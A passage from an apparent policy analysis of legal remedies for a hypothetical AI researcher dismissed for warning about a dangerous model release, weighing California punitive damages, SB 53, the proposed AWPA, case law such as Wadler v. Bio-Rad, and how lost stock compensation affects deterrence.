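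The court held that a managing agent must have enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The power to hire and fire is not enough. The zone manager who dismissed White met this test, so White kept the award.

At a large AI company, R's immediate manager would probably fail the test. An executive who decides which safety tests a model must pass might meet it, and so might a co-founder such as Jimmy Ba, whom Devin Kim accuses of dismissing him from xAI. Juries make this distinction. The appellate law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a harassment case in which the jury decided that the harasser was not a managing agent and awarded no punitive damages against the company.

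If a junior manager made the decision, R can write to the company's general counsel or directors, describe the warning and its timing, and ask them to reverse the dismissal. An officer who learns that the dismissal was retaliation and lets it stand may have approved it.

SB 53 may help other researchers show what officers knew. Section 1107.1, as printed by FindLaw, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. Those records could prove that an officer knew about a warning, though perhaps not who gave it. R may not have this evidence because R went straight to a manager.

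### Wadler v. Bio-Rad

Sanford Wadler was the general counsel of Bio-Rad, a life sciences company in California. Bio-Rad was already dealing with possible bribery in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia when he began to suspect it in China too. He had found missing sales records, shipments padded with free products, and contracts without the usual anti-bribery terms. In February 2013 he reported this to the board's audit committee instead of the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, because he believed senior managers must have known.

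According to the Ninth Circuit's *Sanford Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc* (2019), Schwartz told the head of human resources two days after learning of the memo that Wadler had been "acting a little bizarre lately". By March he was "entirely frustrated" with Wadler, but thought he had to keep him until the company settled with the government. On June 4, an outside law firm told the board that it had found no evidence of violations in China. Schwartz dismissed Wadler three days later.

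Bio-Rad said that Wadler had shouted at colleagues and pounded on tables, and it produced a negative performance review dated April 2013. The file's metadata showed that it was created in July, a month after the dismissal. Schwartz had told the Labor Department in a sworn declaration that the review was a "true and correct copy", according to Courthouse News. At trial, he said he had started it in handwritten notes and typed it up later. Zuckerman Law's *whistleblower retaliation verdict* suggests that the backdating prompted the large punitive award, which seems likely because a false document is strong evidence of a cover-up. Because Schwartz was an officer, Wadler could also easily attribute the conduct to the company.

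Wadler asked for $35 million, including $2.96 million for past losses, $5.33 million for future losses and $27 million in punitive damages. In February 2017 the jury awarded the full amount for past losses, nothing for future losses, and $5 million in punitive damages. The judge then doubled the award for past losses under Dodd-Frank.

| Award against Bio-Rad, before interest and legal fees | After the trial | After the appeal |
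|---|---|---|
| Past losses | $2.96m | $2.96m |
| Dodd-Frank doubling | $2.96m | $0 |
| Punitive damages | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| **Total** | **$10.92m** | **$7.96m** |

The Ninth Circuit removed the doubling in 2019 because Wadler had reported only inside the company, and the Supreme Court had decided Digital Realty while the appeal was pending.

The appeals court also set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the federal law against bribing foreign officials, was a "rule or regulation" of the SEC. The Act is a statute, so reporting a violation of it does not automatically bring Sarbanes-Oxley protection. The court left the trial judge to decide whether to hold a new trial, and warned against compensating Wadler twice for the same loss.

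The wrongful discharge verdict survived because it did not depend on Sarbanes-Oxley. The jury must have found that Bio-Rad dismissed Wadler for reporting what he reasonably believed were breaches of the bribery law. Bio-Rad did not dispute that California public policy protects such a report, so the court assumed it does. The jury had awarded the $2.96 million on all three claims and the punitive damages on this one alone, so both amounts stood. Bio-Rad also agreed to pay $3.5 million in legal fees and costs.

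Wadler still received nearly $8 million after losing his federal awards because he had added a state claim with an independent basis. R should likewise base the wrongful discharge claim on more than one statute if the facts allow it. If R reasonably believed that the planned release would breach the company's safety framework, R could cite SB 53's framework rules as well as section 1107.1.

The verdict may also help R claim compensation for lost stock. Shearman & Sterling's *California Jury Finds That Bio-Rad Violated The Whistleblower Protections* (2017) describes the $2.96 million as lost wages and stock options. Bio-Rad's economist had challenged a $2 million claim for the options, according to Law360's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc. et al*. The jury awarded everything Wadler sought for past losses, so options probably made up about two-thirds of the $2.96 million.

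If so, the trial judge treated lost stock options as back pay and doubled them, which is what R would ask a court to do under AWPA. The case is a more direct example than Greene v. Safeway because AWPA uses Dodd-Frank's wording. But the Ninth Circuit removed the doubling for another reason and did not say whether the doubled amount should have included options.

### The constitutional limits

The Supreme Court has held that a grossly excessive punitive award violates the constitutional right to due process. In BMW v. Gore (1996), a man had bought a new BMW without knowing that the company had repainted it. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court struck down the reduced award, which was still 500 times the loss.

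Since then, judges have reviewed these awards by asking how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. State Farm v. Campbell (2003) tightened the second test. An insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver, exposing him to a judgment far above his policy limit. He won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from the insurer. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It added that a ratio of 4 to 1 is close to the limit in many cases, and that the limit may be 1 to 1 when the compensation is already substantial.

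R's compensatory damages would be substantial if they included stock. The most worrying precedent for R is Roby v. McKesson (2009), in which a company dismissed an employee for absences caused by panic attacks. The jury awarded $15 million in punitive damages, and California's Supreme Court cut this to $1.905 million, equal to the compensatory damages.

Courts sometimes accept ratios above 1 to 1. In *Edwin Hardeman v. Monsanto Company* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a man who blamed his cancer on a weedkiller keep $20 million in punitive damages on top of about $5.3 million in compensation, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. The trial judge had already reduced the punitive award from $75 million. Horvitz & Levy complain that a California appeals court went well above 1 to 1 in another case without explaining why it departed from State Farm's reasoning.

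Judges treat misconduct as more reprehensible when it involves physical harm, disregard for other people's safety, repetition or deliberate deceit. R's own harm is financial, which favours a low ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. R can answer that dismissing someone for warning about a biological weapon shows disregard for public safety. A court can punish the company only for what it did to R, so R could cite the public danger to show how bad the dismissal was, but not to claim damages on the public's behalf.

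The comparison with civil penalties also hurts R's case. California's penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000, and the company will argue that this shows lawmakers do not consider the offence very serious. A low penalty can therefore reduce a punitive award, as well as being a weak deterrent.

### What stock does to the ratio

Since judges compare punitive damages with the loss, the maximum depends heavily on whether the loss includes equity.

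| What R's compensation covers | Compensation | Punitive damages at 1 to 1 | Punitive damages at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages only | $0.8m | $0.8m | $3.2m |
| Wages and RSUs | $9.1m | $9.1m | $36.4m |
| Wages, RSUs and cancelled options | $17.1m | $17.1m | $68.4m |

At the same 4 to 1 ratio, counting the RSUs raises the punitive award from $3.2 million to $36.4 million. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, since courts tend to allow higher ratios when compensatory damages are low. R might get 4 to 1 on wages alone, for a total of $4.0 million, but only 1 to 1 once the RSUs count, for a total of $18.2 million. Even 9 to 1 on wages alone would give R a total of only $8.0 million, less than the $9.1 million R lost in a dismissal without cause.

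Wadler's award shows the same effect. His $5 million in punitive damages was 1.7 times his compensation. Without the $2 million for options, his compensation would have been $0.96 million, and the punitive damages would have been more than five times that amount. Bio-Rad would have had a much better argument for reducing them.

If a judge reinstates R and restores the RSUs, R's cash compensation may be only $0.8 million, and the company could ask the court to use that figure for the ratio. R's best reply is that under BMW v. Gore, courts compare punitive damages with the harm, and the company took away $8.3 million of stock, even if a judge later made it give the stock back.

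Under Adams v. Murakami (1991), California also requires the employee to present evidence of the defendant's finances, so that the award is large enough to punish the defendant but not to ruin it. A listed company's accounts are public, but R would normally need a judge's permission to obtain a private company's accounts before trial. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so the company would have to pay the award itself.

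### Civil penalties

Section 1102.5, as FindLaw prints it, makes an employer liable for up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. In setting the amount, the Labor Commissioner must consider the seriousness of the violation, the economic or mental harm, and the chilling effect on other staff. For R, the maximum for one violation is about 0.1% of the $9.1 million loss.

LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving the $10,000 penalty unchanged while allowing penalties of up to $1 million for other violations. If R reported only a danger and not a breach of law, the company may owe no specific civil penalty at all for retaliating. The $10,000 penalty applies to violations of "this section", meaning section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 has no penalty of its own. The California Labor Commissioner's *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, a list dated June 2026, includes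 section 1102.5 but not section 1107.1.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaches SB 53's transparency or incident-reporting duties, or its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and the section gives the whistleblower no share. The section does not mention retaliation, which SB 53 deals with separately in the Labor Code. So the company could owe up to $1 million for the release R warned about, but nothing under this section for dismissing R.

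There may be an exception if a company promises, in the framework it publishes under SB 53, a policy to protect staff from retaliation for reporting breaches of its rules. Punishing a researcher for such a report would then arguably break the framework, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. Anthropic promised such a policy in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which set out its rules for managing dangerous abilities in its models. But a company worried about the penalty could leave the promise out of its framework.

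The SEC can also fine companies that retaliate against people who reported to it, or that use contracts to discourage such reports. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over contracts that kept clients from approaching the SEC voluntarily. These fines normally go to the government or to harmed investors. R never contacted the SEC, so the dismissal itself would not lead to this kind of fine.

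### Criminal penalties

Retaliation can also be a crime. Under California *Labor Code section 1103*, an individual who violates the chapter containing section 1102.5 faces up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A corporation faces a fine of up to $5,000. SB 53's whistleblower rules are not in that chapter, so section 1103 does not appear to cover retaliation for a report of danger alone.

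California also makes it a misdemeanour for an employer to wilfully refuse to reinstate an employee found eligible through a specified procedure, according to a bill summary from the California Legislature (2017). The federal penalty is much heavier. Sarbanes-Oxley made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. Prosecutors rarely use this provision, and it would not cover R's report to a manager.

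A $5,000 fine is trivial for a large AI company. A manager might worry more about a criminal record or a year in jail, but only if prosecution were realistic.

### The dispute over large awards

One argument for punitive damages is that compensation can be too small to justify a lawsuit. Trevor Murray's legal costs against UBS were almost twice his award, and Bio-Rad paid more for Wadler's lawyers than for his lost pay and options. A losing employer may have to pay the employee's legal costs, but the employee's lawyer gets nothing from the employer if the case fails. A chance of punitive damages gives lawyers more reason to take that risk.

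Opponents object that punitive damages give the employee a windfall. If R received $9.1 million in compensation and $36.4 million in punitive damages, R would collect five times the loss, and the public that the warning was meant to protect would receive nothing. The objection is fair when the compensation includes the RSUs, but much weaker when a court counts only wages, because R could then receive punitive damages at 4 to 1 and still recover less than half of the loss.

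Large awards may also encourage weak claims. An employee who expects to be dismissed could report a concern first and use it as leverage. Bio-Rad accused Wadler of doing this, and its lawyer said Wadler had searched online for employment lawyers before sending his memo. The jury disagreed, although the outside investigation had found no bribery in China. The need for clear and convincing evidence of malice should defeat most weak claims for punitive damages at trial, but it has less effect on settlements. Even a 5% chance of a $36.4 million award adds $1.82 million, more than twice R's lost wages, to what the company might pay to avoid a trial.

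Juries are also hard to predict. In these California employment cases, they chose very different ratios.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive damages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freund v. Nycomed Amersham | $1.15m | $1.15m | 1.0 to 1 |
| Wadler v. Bio-Rad, before doubling | $2.96m | $5.0m | 1.7 to 1 |
| Roque v. Octapharma Plasma | $2.2m | $9.0m | 4.1 to 1 |
| White v. Ultramar | $42,000 | $300,000 | 7.1 to 1 |

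These figures are the juries' awards, before any changes by judges. Proskauer's *Freund v. Nycomed Amersham* (2003) concerns an employee who complained about laboratory safety and lost his job for "disruptive behavior". Venable's *Roque v. Octapharma Plasma Inc* (2025) describes an age and disability case in which the plaintiff gave up her claim for economic losses, so all of the $2.2 million was for physical injury and distress.

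Two juries can award very different amounts for the same events. Owen Diaz sued Tesla over racist abuse at its factory in Fremont, California, and in 2021 a jury awarded him about $137 million. The judge cut this to $15 million. Diaz refused that amount and chose a retrial on damages, where the second jury awarded less than $4 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Owen Diaz v. Tesla, Inc., et al*. The constitutional limits make very large awards less likely to survive, but neither an employer nor an employee deciding whether to report a danger can estimate the employer's liability with much confidence.

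A fixed civil penalty is easier to predict and avoids the windfall if the state keeps the money. But if only the attorney general can seek it, a dismissed researcher depends on an office with many other cases to take this one.

As a compromise, California claimed 75% of punitive awards for a public fund between 2004 and 2006. Under that rule, the state would have taken $27.3 million of R's $36.4 million punitive award and left R with $9.1 million on top of compensation. But the two sides can avoid the state's claim by settling before judgment. Any settlement that paid R between $9.1 million and $36.4 million on top of compensation would leave both sides better off and the state with nothing.

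## Testing whether the expected cost deters retaliation

Damages and penalties deter an employer only to the extent that it expects to pay them. Most retaliation disputes end without a published figure, but two recent cases show how much a company can end up paying and how long an employee may have to wait.

### Zornoza and Erhart

Carlos Domenech Zornoza ran TerraForm Power and TerraForm Global, two subsidiaries of the energy company SunEdison. In late 2015 he told SunEdison's directors that its chief executive and chief financial officer were misleading investors about how much cash it had. The companies dismissed him that November, within weeks of his first reports, and SunEdison filed for bankruptcy five months later.

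According to Hinckley Allen, the law firm that represented him, Zornoza complained to the Labor Department in May 2016, waited 27 months without a decision, and then moved the case to federal court. In January 2025 a judge ruled that the two TerraForm companies had violated Sarbanes-Oxley. The day before the damages trial was due to start, they agreed to pay him $34.5 million. The firm calls this the largest documented recovery for retaliation under the Act.

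Zornoza had asked for more than $35 million, which Proskauer says included back pay, interest, benefits and lost stock grants. If the claim was only slightly above $35 million, he recovered almost all of it. The companies probably would not have agreed to pay that much if they had been confident the judge would exclude the stock. But a settlement sets no precedent, and neither side has published how much of the money was for stock.

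Charles Erhart, a junior auditor at BofI Federal Bank in California, won much less. He reported suspected wrongdoing to his supervisor and then to the bank's regulator, and the bank dismissed him in June 2015, officially for not returning from medical leave. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1 million for retaliation, and $500,000 for defamation because the chief executive had told investors that Erhart was incompetent.

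None of the $1.5 million was for lost pay. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023) explains that Erhart had never given the bank an estimate of his lost wages and benefits, so the judge barred him from claiming them. This also ended his Dodd-Frank claim. The jury thought the bank should pay punitive damages but could not agree on an amount, and a second jury awarded none. R could likewise lose an $8.3 million stock claim by not giving the employer an estimate of the loss before trial.

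Proskauer reports that the judge added $2.4 million for Erhart's lawyers and $170,000 in interest, so the case cost the bank about $4.1 million before its own legal fees. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025). The Supreme Court refused to hear the bank's appeal that October, more than ten years after the dismissal, according to Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025). The bank had also brought six claims against Erhart, all of which the jury rejected, and had sued his mother and his former girlfriend.

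### How often complaints succeed

Sarbanes-Oxley complaints go first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation under 25 federal statutes. The table totals OSHA's results for these complaints from fiscal 2018 through 2023, still the latest year on the agency's *Data and Statistics* page.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
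| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| The two sides settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The employee moved the case to court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew the complaint | 83 | 10% |
| **Total** | **803** | |

About 21% of these complaints brought the employee something, nearly always through a settlement. That is not a good estimate of R's chances, because some of the dismissed complaints will have been late or about conduct that the Act does not cover, and employees with strong cases and good lawyers often go to court, as Zornoza did. But the figures don't include the size of the settlements, and some may have been for only a few months' pay.

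Complaints can also take a long time. In fiscal 2025, OSHA's open cases had been pending for an average of 151 days, down from 187 the year before. This average doesn't measure the time to a decision, because those cases were still open. The agency admits that a large backlog could deter workers from reporting hazards.

Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* notes that the Labor Department's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, although it took on more cases. The fiscal 2027 budget request would move enforcement of 24 of the 25 whistleblower statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights. The law firm thinks this could change the pace of investigations but can't yet say how. If the AWPA passed, complaints under it would also start at the Labor Department, so delays there would affect AI researchers.

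Published verdicts and settlements are misleading because they come from unusual cases. An employer that expects to lose will often pay for a confidential settlement, and an employee with a weak case usually gives up early. The cases that reach a verdict tend to be close ones in which neither side would compromise. Lawyers also publicise their biggest wins. Zornoza's settlement is public partly because he negotiated a press release as one of its terms. He was also a chief executive, with a far larger claim than most employees could bring.

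### How large an award would have to be

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *Punitive Damages* (1998), worked out how much a wrongdoer should pay when some wrongdoers escape liability. If a wrong causes harm H, and the wrongdoer is held liable with probability p, the total damages D should be:

D = H ÷ p

The wrongdoer then pays p × D on average, which equals H, the same as if it had paid for the harm every time. Punitive damages are the difference between D and the compensation.

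R loses $9.1 million if dismissed without cause. If p is 25%, the company should pay $36.4 million when R wins, of which $27.3 million is punitive. If p is 5%, it should pay $182 million.

p is the chance that a company that retaliates will have to pay, counting cases where the employee never sues. If only one in five employees in R's position sued, and a quarter of those won, p would be 5%. OSHA's figures show how much the answer depends on p. Treating every settlement as a finding of liability gives a p of about 21% and total damages of about $44 million. Counting only the nine findings for the employee gives a p of about 1% and an absurd total of more than $800 million.

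The table compares both sums with what R could win, assuming that R meets each law's conditions.

| Legal route | Total award | Share of $36.4m (p = 25%) | Share of $182m (p = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single back pay, wages only | $0.8m | 2% | 0.4% |
| Double back pay, wages only | $1.6m | 4% | 0.9% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1102.5 or British law, with the RSUs | $9.1m | 25% | 5% |
| AWPA, or Dodd-Frank with Sarbanes-Oxley, RSUs counted once | $9.9m | 27% | 5% |
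| AWPA, RSUs doubled | $18.2m | 50% | 10% |
| California wrongful discharge, punitive damages at 1 to 1 | $18.2m | 50% | 10% |
| California wrongful discharge, punitive damages at 4 to 1 | $45.5m | 125% | 25% |

Only the last route reaches $36.4 million, and none comes near $182 million. Even punitive damages of nine times the compensatory damages, about the most that courts allow, would bring the total to only $91 million.

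The outcomes in the last two rows are also less likely than the others, because R must prove malice by a senior person as well as retaliation. Suppose R has a 25% chance of winning and, if R wins, a 25% chance of also getting punitive damages of four times the compensatory award. The company's expected payment is then about $4.6 million, half of R's loss.

Zornoza's settlement fails the same test. He recovered roughly what he said he had lost, so settlements of that size would make employers bear the full harm only if they had to pay one every time they retaliated.

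The formula may still set the award too low in R's case, because it counts only R's own loss of $9.1 million. If R's colleagues see what happened and keep quiet about the next dangerous model, the public may be harmed too, and nobody can put a reliable dollar figure on that harm. Setting the award too high is also risky. Because courts make mistakes, a company facing a possible $182 million award might keep a researcher who really was careless with test results about biological weapons.

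### What the company gains

An executive who wants to get rid of R will probably think about the company's gain rather than R's loss. Cancelling the RSUs saves $8.3 million, less the cost of stock for R's replacement. At the startup rate of $2–4 million over four years, that stock costs $1–2 million over the two years in question. The replacement's salary takes the place of R's, so the company gains $6.3–7.3 million before the cost of any claim by R.

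If R can win only doubled wages, the company gains from the dismissal even if it is certain to lose the case. If R can win $9.1 million, dismissal is profitable unless the company's chance of losing is above 69–80%. That threshold falls to 35–40% for an award of $18.2 million and to 14–16% for $45.5 million. These figures leave out legal fees, which can be large, and the company must pay its own lawyers even if it wins.

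Few executives would dismiss a good researcher just to save on stock. The saving comes as a slightly larger share of the company for the other shareholders, not as cash, and the replacement may be worse at the job. But the saving does mean that the company may not face the cost of a payout, which is the usual financial reason to hesitate.

A larger gain may come from releasing a model on time. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 averaged about $36 million a day, roughly the total that the formula requires when p is 25%. If R's objections would delay a release by ten days, and each day of delay would cost a tenth of a day's revenue, silencing R would be worth another $36 million.

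A company's size matters mainly because a larger company may have more to gain from a dismissal. Cameron reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, and an award of $182 million is about 0.2% of that. That small share doesn't make the award trivial, because a rich company has no more reason than a poor one to lose money on a dismissal.

Insurance can weaken the deterrent further. Many companies buy employment practices insurance, which typically covers legal fees, settlements and judgments in retaliation cases. Besides banning insurance for punitive damages, California does not let insurers pay for losses that the policyholder caused wilfully, and some policies exclude lost stock. An award that includes equity may therefore cost the company more of its own money than an award of wages.

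The people who decide on a dismissal may pay nothing. Zornoza sued several directors and executives personally, but only the two companies went to trial, and by then they had new owners. In announcing the settlement, TerraForm Power (2025) noted that the investment group Brookfield and its partners had bought both companies after the dismissal. It did not disclose whether an insurer had contributed. Unless insurance or the terms of the sale shifted the cost, Brookfield and its partners paid for a dismissal that others had decided on.

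California's wrongful discharge claim can be brought only against the employer, so R's manager would not be personally liable for the award. A manager whose bonus depends on the release date could gain from dismissing R and leave the shareholders to pay. Personal liability of the kind British directors faced in the Osipov case would address this problem better than a larger award against the company.

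### Publicity, departures and regulators

BofI probably lost more from bad publicity than from the verdict. When Erhart's lawsuit became public in October 2015, the bank's shares fell by about 30% in a day, reducing its market value by hundreds of millions of dollars. Shareholders also sued. Investors were reacting to his allegations about the bank, not to his dismissal. But a dismissed employee has a reason to file a public lawsuit, and an executive who knew of this example might hesitate to retaliate.

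There is also evidence that publicity influences other employers. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson found that one OSHA press release about a workplace's serious safety violations improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry about as much as 210 inspections. But OSHA issued those releases after inspecting the workplaces, whereas the public may not know whom to believe when a researcher and a company give conflicting accounts of a dismissal.

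OpenAI gave up its exit terms within a week of the first press report, faster than any court would have acted. Researchers who choose an employer partly for its safety record may also leave or turn down offers after a dismissal like R's. Regulators may ask about the release R opposed, and a lawsuit can force the company to hand over internal messages. For a company that markets itself on safety, these costs could easily exceed $9.1 million.

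Reputational costs are still an unreliable deterrent. Most dismissals never make the news, and a confidential settlement or arbitration can keep R's dismissal private. R could also lose the protection of section 1107.1 by going public, because the section does not cover reports to journalists. A story that embarrasses the company can also discourage its staff from speaking up, because it reminds them what can happen to someone who does.

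### A certain loss and an uncertain award

R has to decide whether to give the warning before knowing how any claim would turn out. If the company retaliates, R loses the salary and stock at once and may recover them years later. If R had a 25% chance of winning $36.4 million, the company's expected cost would equal R's full loss, but R would still have a 75% chance of getting nothing.

Economists often model caution about large losses by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. The table applies this assumption to R, who has $1 million in savings, and leaves out tax and delay. In both columns, the award is the loss divided by 25%.

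| | Dismissal without cause | Dismissal for cause |
|---|---|---|
| R's wealth if never dismissed | $18.1m | $18.1m |
| Award if R wins | $36.4m | $68.4m |
| Company's expected payment | $9.1m | $17.1m |
| R's wealth if the claim fails | $9.0m | $1.0m |
| Certain sum that R would value equally | $13.5m | $2.9m |

On paper the company pays for all the harm in both cases. But measured by what the gamble is worth to R, R is still $4.6 million worse off in the first case and $15.2 million worse off in the second. The difference comes from the vested options, which R keeps in a dismissal without cause, so a failed claim is painful but not ruinous.

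The warning can also cost R money even if the company does not retaliate. If the warning became public and the shares fell by 30%, as BofI's did, R's 200,000 options and RSUs would lose about $5 million. No retaliation law compensates for that loss, because it comes from the news rather than from retaliation.

### What research shows about pay and reporting

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016) examines whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. It starts with shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2011 that accused companies of misreporting their finances. AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016) puts the sample at 784 cases, covering 663 companies and 1,243 years of alleged violations. The study compares these companies with a control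 group and with their own behaviour in other years.

The finance magazine CFO reports that during the alleged misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in the control group. Among the accused companies, those with a whistleblower had granted 1.37%, and those without one 2.44%, or 78% more (Posner, 2016).

Options could discourage reporting because an employee loses them on dismissal, or because exposing a fraud lowers the share price. The study can't easily separate these explanations, and better remedies for retaliation would help only with the first. Fast-growing companies may grant more options and be harder for employees to understand, which would produce the same pattern even if no company meant to buy silence. The lawsuits alleged frauds that were not proven. In a published reply, Sloan (2016)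 calls the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

The study offers some evidence about AI companies, but they fall far outside the range it covers. At accused companies that had a whistleblower, employees held options on an average of 3.47% of the shares. At Anthropic, staff options alone come to more than a tenth of the number of shares under its lock-up agreements. The pressure to stay quiet could be much stronger there, or it could affect people differently if they joined partly because they worry about AI.

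Unemployment insurance provides better evidence that the cost of retaliation matters. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in state benefits, which make losing a job less costly but do not directly affect workplace safety. Employees filed more safety complaints after the increases. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were justified. The effects were concentrated in companies that seemed more likely to retaliate, such as those with poor staff relations.

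The result of that study should not be applied directly to R, because the benefits it examined were modest but prompt and fairly certain, whereas a retaliation award can be large but is slow and uncertain. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, usually for up to 26 weeks, which comes to $11,700, or about 0.1% of R's loss. The study supports the idea that employees report more when they have less to lose, but it cannot show how much of R's stock a law would have to protect.

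R's potential loss is also unusually large for a whistleblower. Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, examined up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the government. More than a third of the employees' cases involved a dismissal, and only 21% involved no retaliation. Even ten years later, the whistleblowers' estimated income was $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues. This estimate is rough because it relies on the median income of each person's neighbourhood, but ten years at that rate comes to at most $65,000, less than 1% of R's $9.1 million.

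Those whistleblowers could expect a reward of about $140,000 on average, which more than covers the typical loss of income but would be of little use to R. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines court decisions that increased the financial incentives to report. After those decisions, more people filed lawsuits, and investigators spent longer on them. So employees respond to money even when it is uncertain and may take years to arrive. A bigger award for lost equity should therefore encourage some researchers to speak, even if it reassures them less than immediate protection.

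A remedy has no effect on people who don't know about it. Heese and Leonelli observe in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (2025) that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblower programs, or doubt that regulators will act on a tip. R's colleagues are well paid and can afford legal advice, but few will have worked out whether their unvested RSUs count as back pay.

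### Deterring the company and reassuring the researcher

A remedy can deter retaliation without reassuring researchers. A $10 million fine that goes to the state could deter the company, but R would get none of it. Rare, very large punitive awards can also raise the company's expected cost to the right level while leaving most dismissed researchers with nothing.

An early injunction can protect R without doing much to deter the company. If a judge restores R's job and vesting schedule in the second month, R loses very little. The injunction also removes one reason to retaliate, because the company no longer saves $8.3 million on the RSUs. But it costs the company little beyond legal fees, and a company that expects most employees not to apply for an injunction may still retaliate. Similarly, an insurer's prompt payment of the full $9.1 million would fully compensate R at little cost to the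 company.

Encouraging employees to report wrongdoing can also weaken the deterrent against it. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which some participants could misbehave, others could report them, and others decided whether to investigate. Legal protection led to more reports, but more of them lacked merit. Investigators therefore had less reason to act on a report, and protection discouraged misbehaviour less than intended. A laboratory game is much simpler than a real workplace, and an expert's written warning about a biological weapon is easier to check than a vague accusation. The result is still a reason to make protection depend on a reasonable belief in the danger.

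### Staff who can afford to speak

A researcher with valuable stock has much to lose, but selling some of it can eventually make the researcher financially independent. Cameron cites estimates that nearly every Anthropic employee became a millionaire on paper when the company listed. An employee who has sold $5 million of shares can pay a lawyer, live without a salary for years and refuse a poor settlement. Similarly, in the table of R's choices, the gamble is much less frightening when R keeps $8.0 million whatever happens.

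Whether the researcher has sold their stock matters, because someone with $10 million of vested stock and no cash still depends on the share price and may lose money by revealing a danger. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman which found that unrestricted stock, which employees are free to sell, seems to reduce whistleblowing.

A wealthy researcher can still lose unvested stock. Someone with $5 million in cash and $8.3 million in unvested RSUs can afford to lose the RSUs, but may not want to. New recruits, who may also be the people who run the tests, have the least protection because they have sold no stock and most of their grants are still unvested.

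Rich employees can also leave. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that many would. A researcher who resigns over a danger may be free to warn the authorities about it, but will no longer be at the company to notice later dangers.

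## Writing equity protection into statutes and contracts

Under every law discussed so far, R has to persuade a judge that phrases such as "back pay" or "make whole" cover lost stock. Congress could settle the question by naming equity in AWPA, and a company could settle it for its own staff by changing its stock plan. The company could also protect R faster than a court can by agreeing in advance to keep R's stock vesting during a dispute.

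### Naming equity in the federal bill

AWPA's text does not mention stock. In July 2026 two non-profits, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), published proposed amendments to fill this and other gaps. The amendments, drafted by Gitau and colleagues, would double back pay "including benefits such as, but not limited to, equity or equity-like compensation". The term "equity-like" should cover OpenAI's profit participation units.

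If a court applied this to everything R lost, R would receive twice the loss. That would be $18.2 million after a dismissal without cause and $34.2 million after a dismissal for cause, when the loss also includes the cancelled options.

Gitau and colleagues put the share of the harm that a remedy covers at 20–30%, which is plausible for some researchers if a court counts only wages. If R is dismissed without cause, doubled wages cover that share of R's loss when the shares trade between about $45 and $72. An OpenAI employee who earns $300,000 and loses a year's salary and a year of the average stock compensation is $1.8 million worse off. Doubled wages would bring $600,000, a third of that. Gitau and colleagues call this same payout too small to deter a large company, so they may have had a similar employee in mind.

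But the range assumes that a court awards nothing for stock, and the same analysis concludes that AWPA as drafted probably covers both vested and unvested equity. If a court followed Greene v. Safeway, R would receive $9.9 million under the current wording, more than the $9.1 million loss. The better argument for the amendment is that it would make recovery for equity more certain. That would also help R in settlement talks, because a company that can still argue for $1.6 million will offer less.

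### What the wording leaves open

The amendment would not give R that certainty. It keeps the phrase "otherwise owed", so the company could still argue that it never owed R unvested stock. The drafters should replace the phrase with a reference to what the employee would have received without the retaliation.

The amendment also sets no valuation date, and doubling gives both sides more reason to dispute which date applies. In the earlier example of shares rising by $5 a quarter, R's RSUs were worth $8.3 million at dismissal and $12.3 million at judgment. Doubling widens that gap from $4.0 million to $8.0 million.

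It is also unclear what happens to stock that would have vested after judgment, or to grants the company had not yet made. If courts doubled only the stock due to vest before judgment, the company would owe R more the longer the case took.

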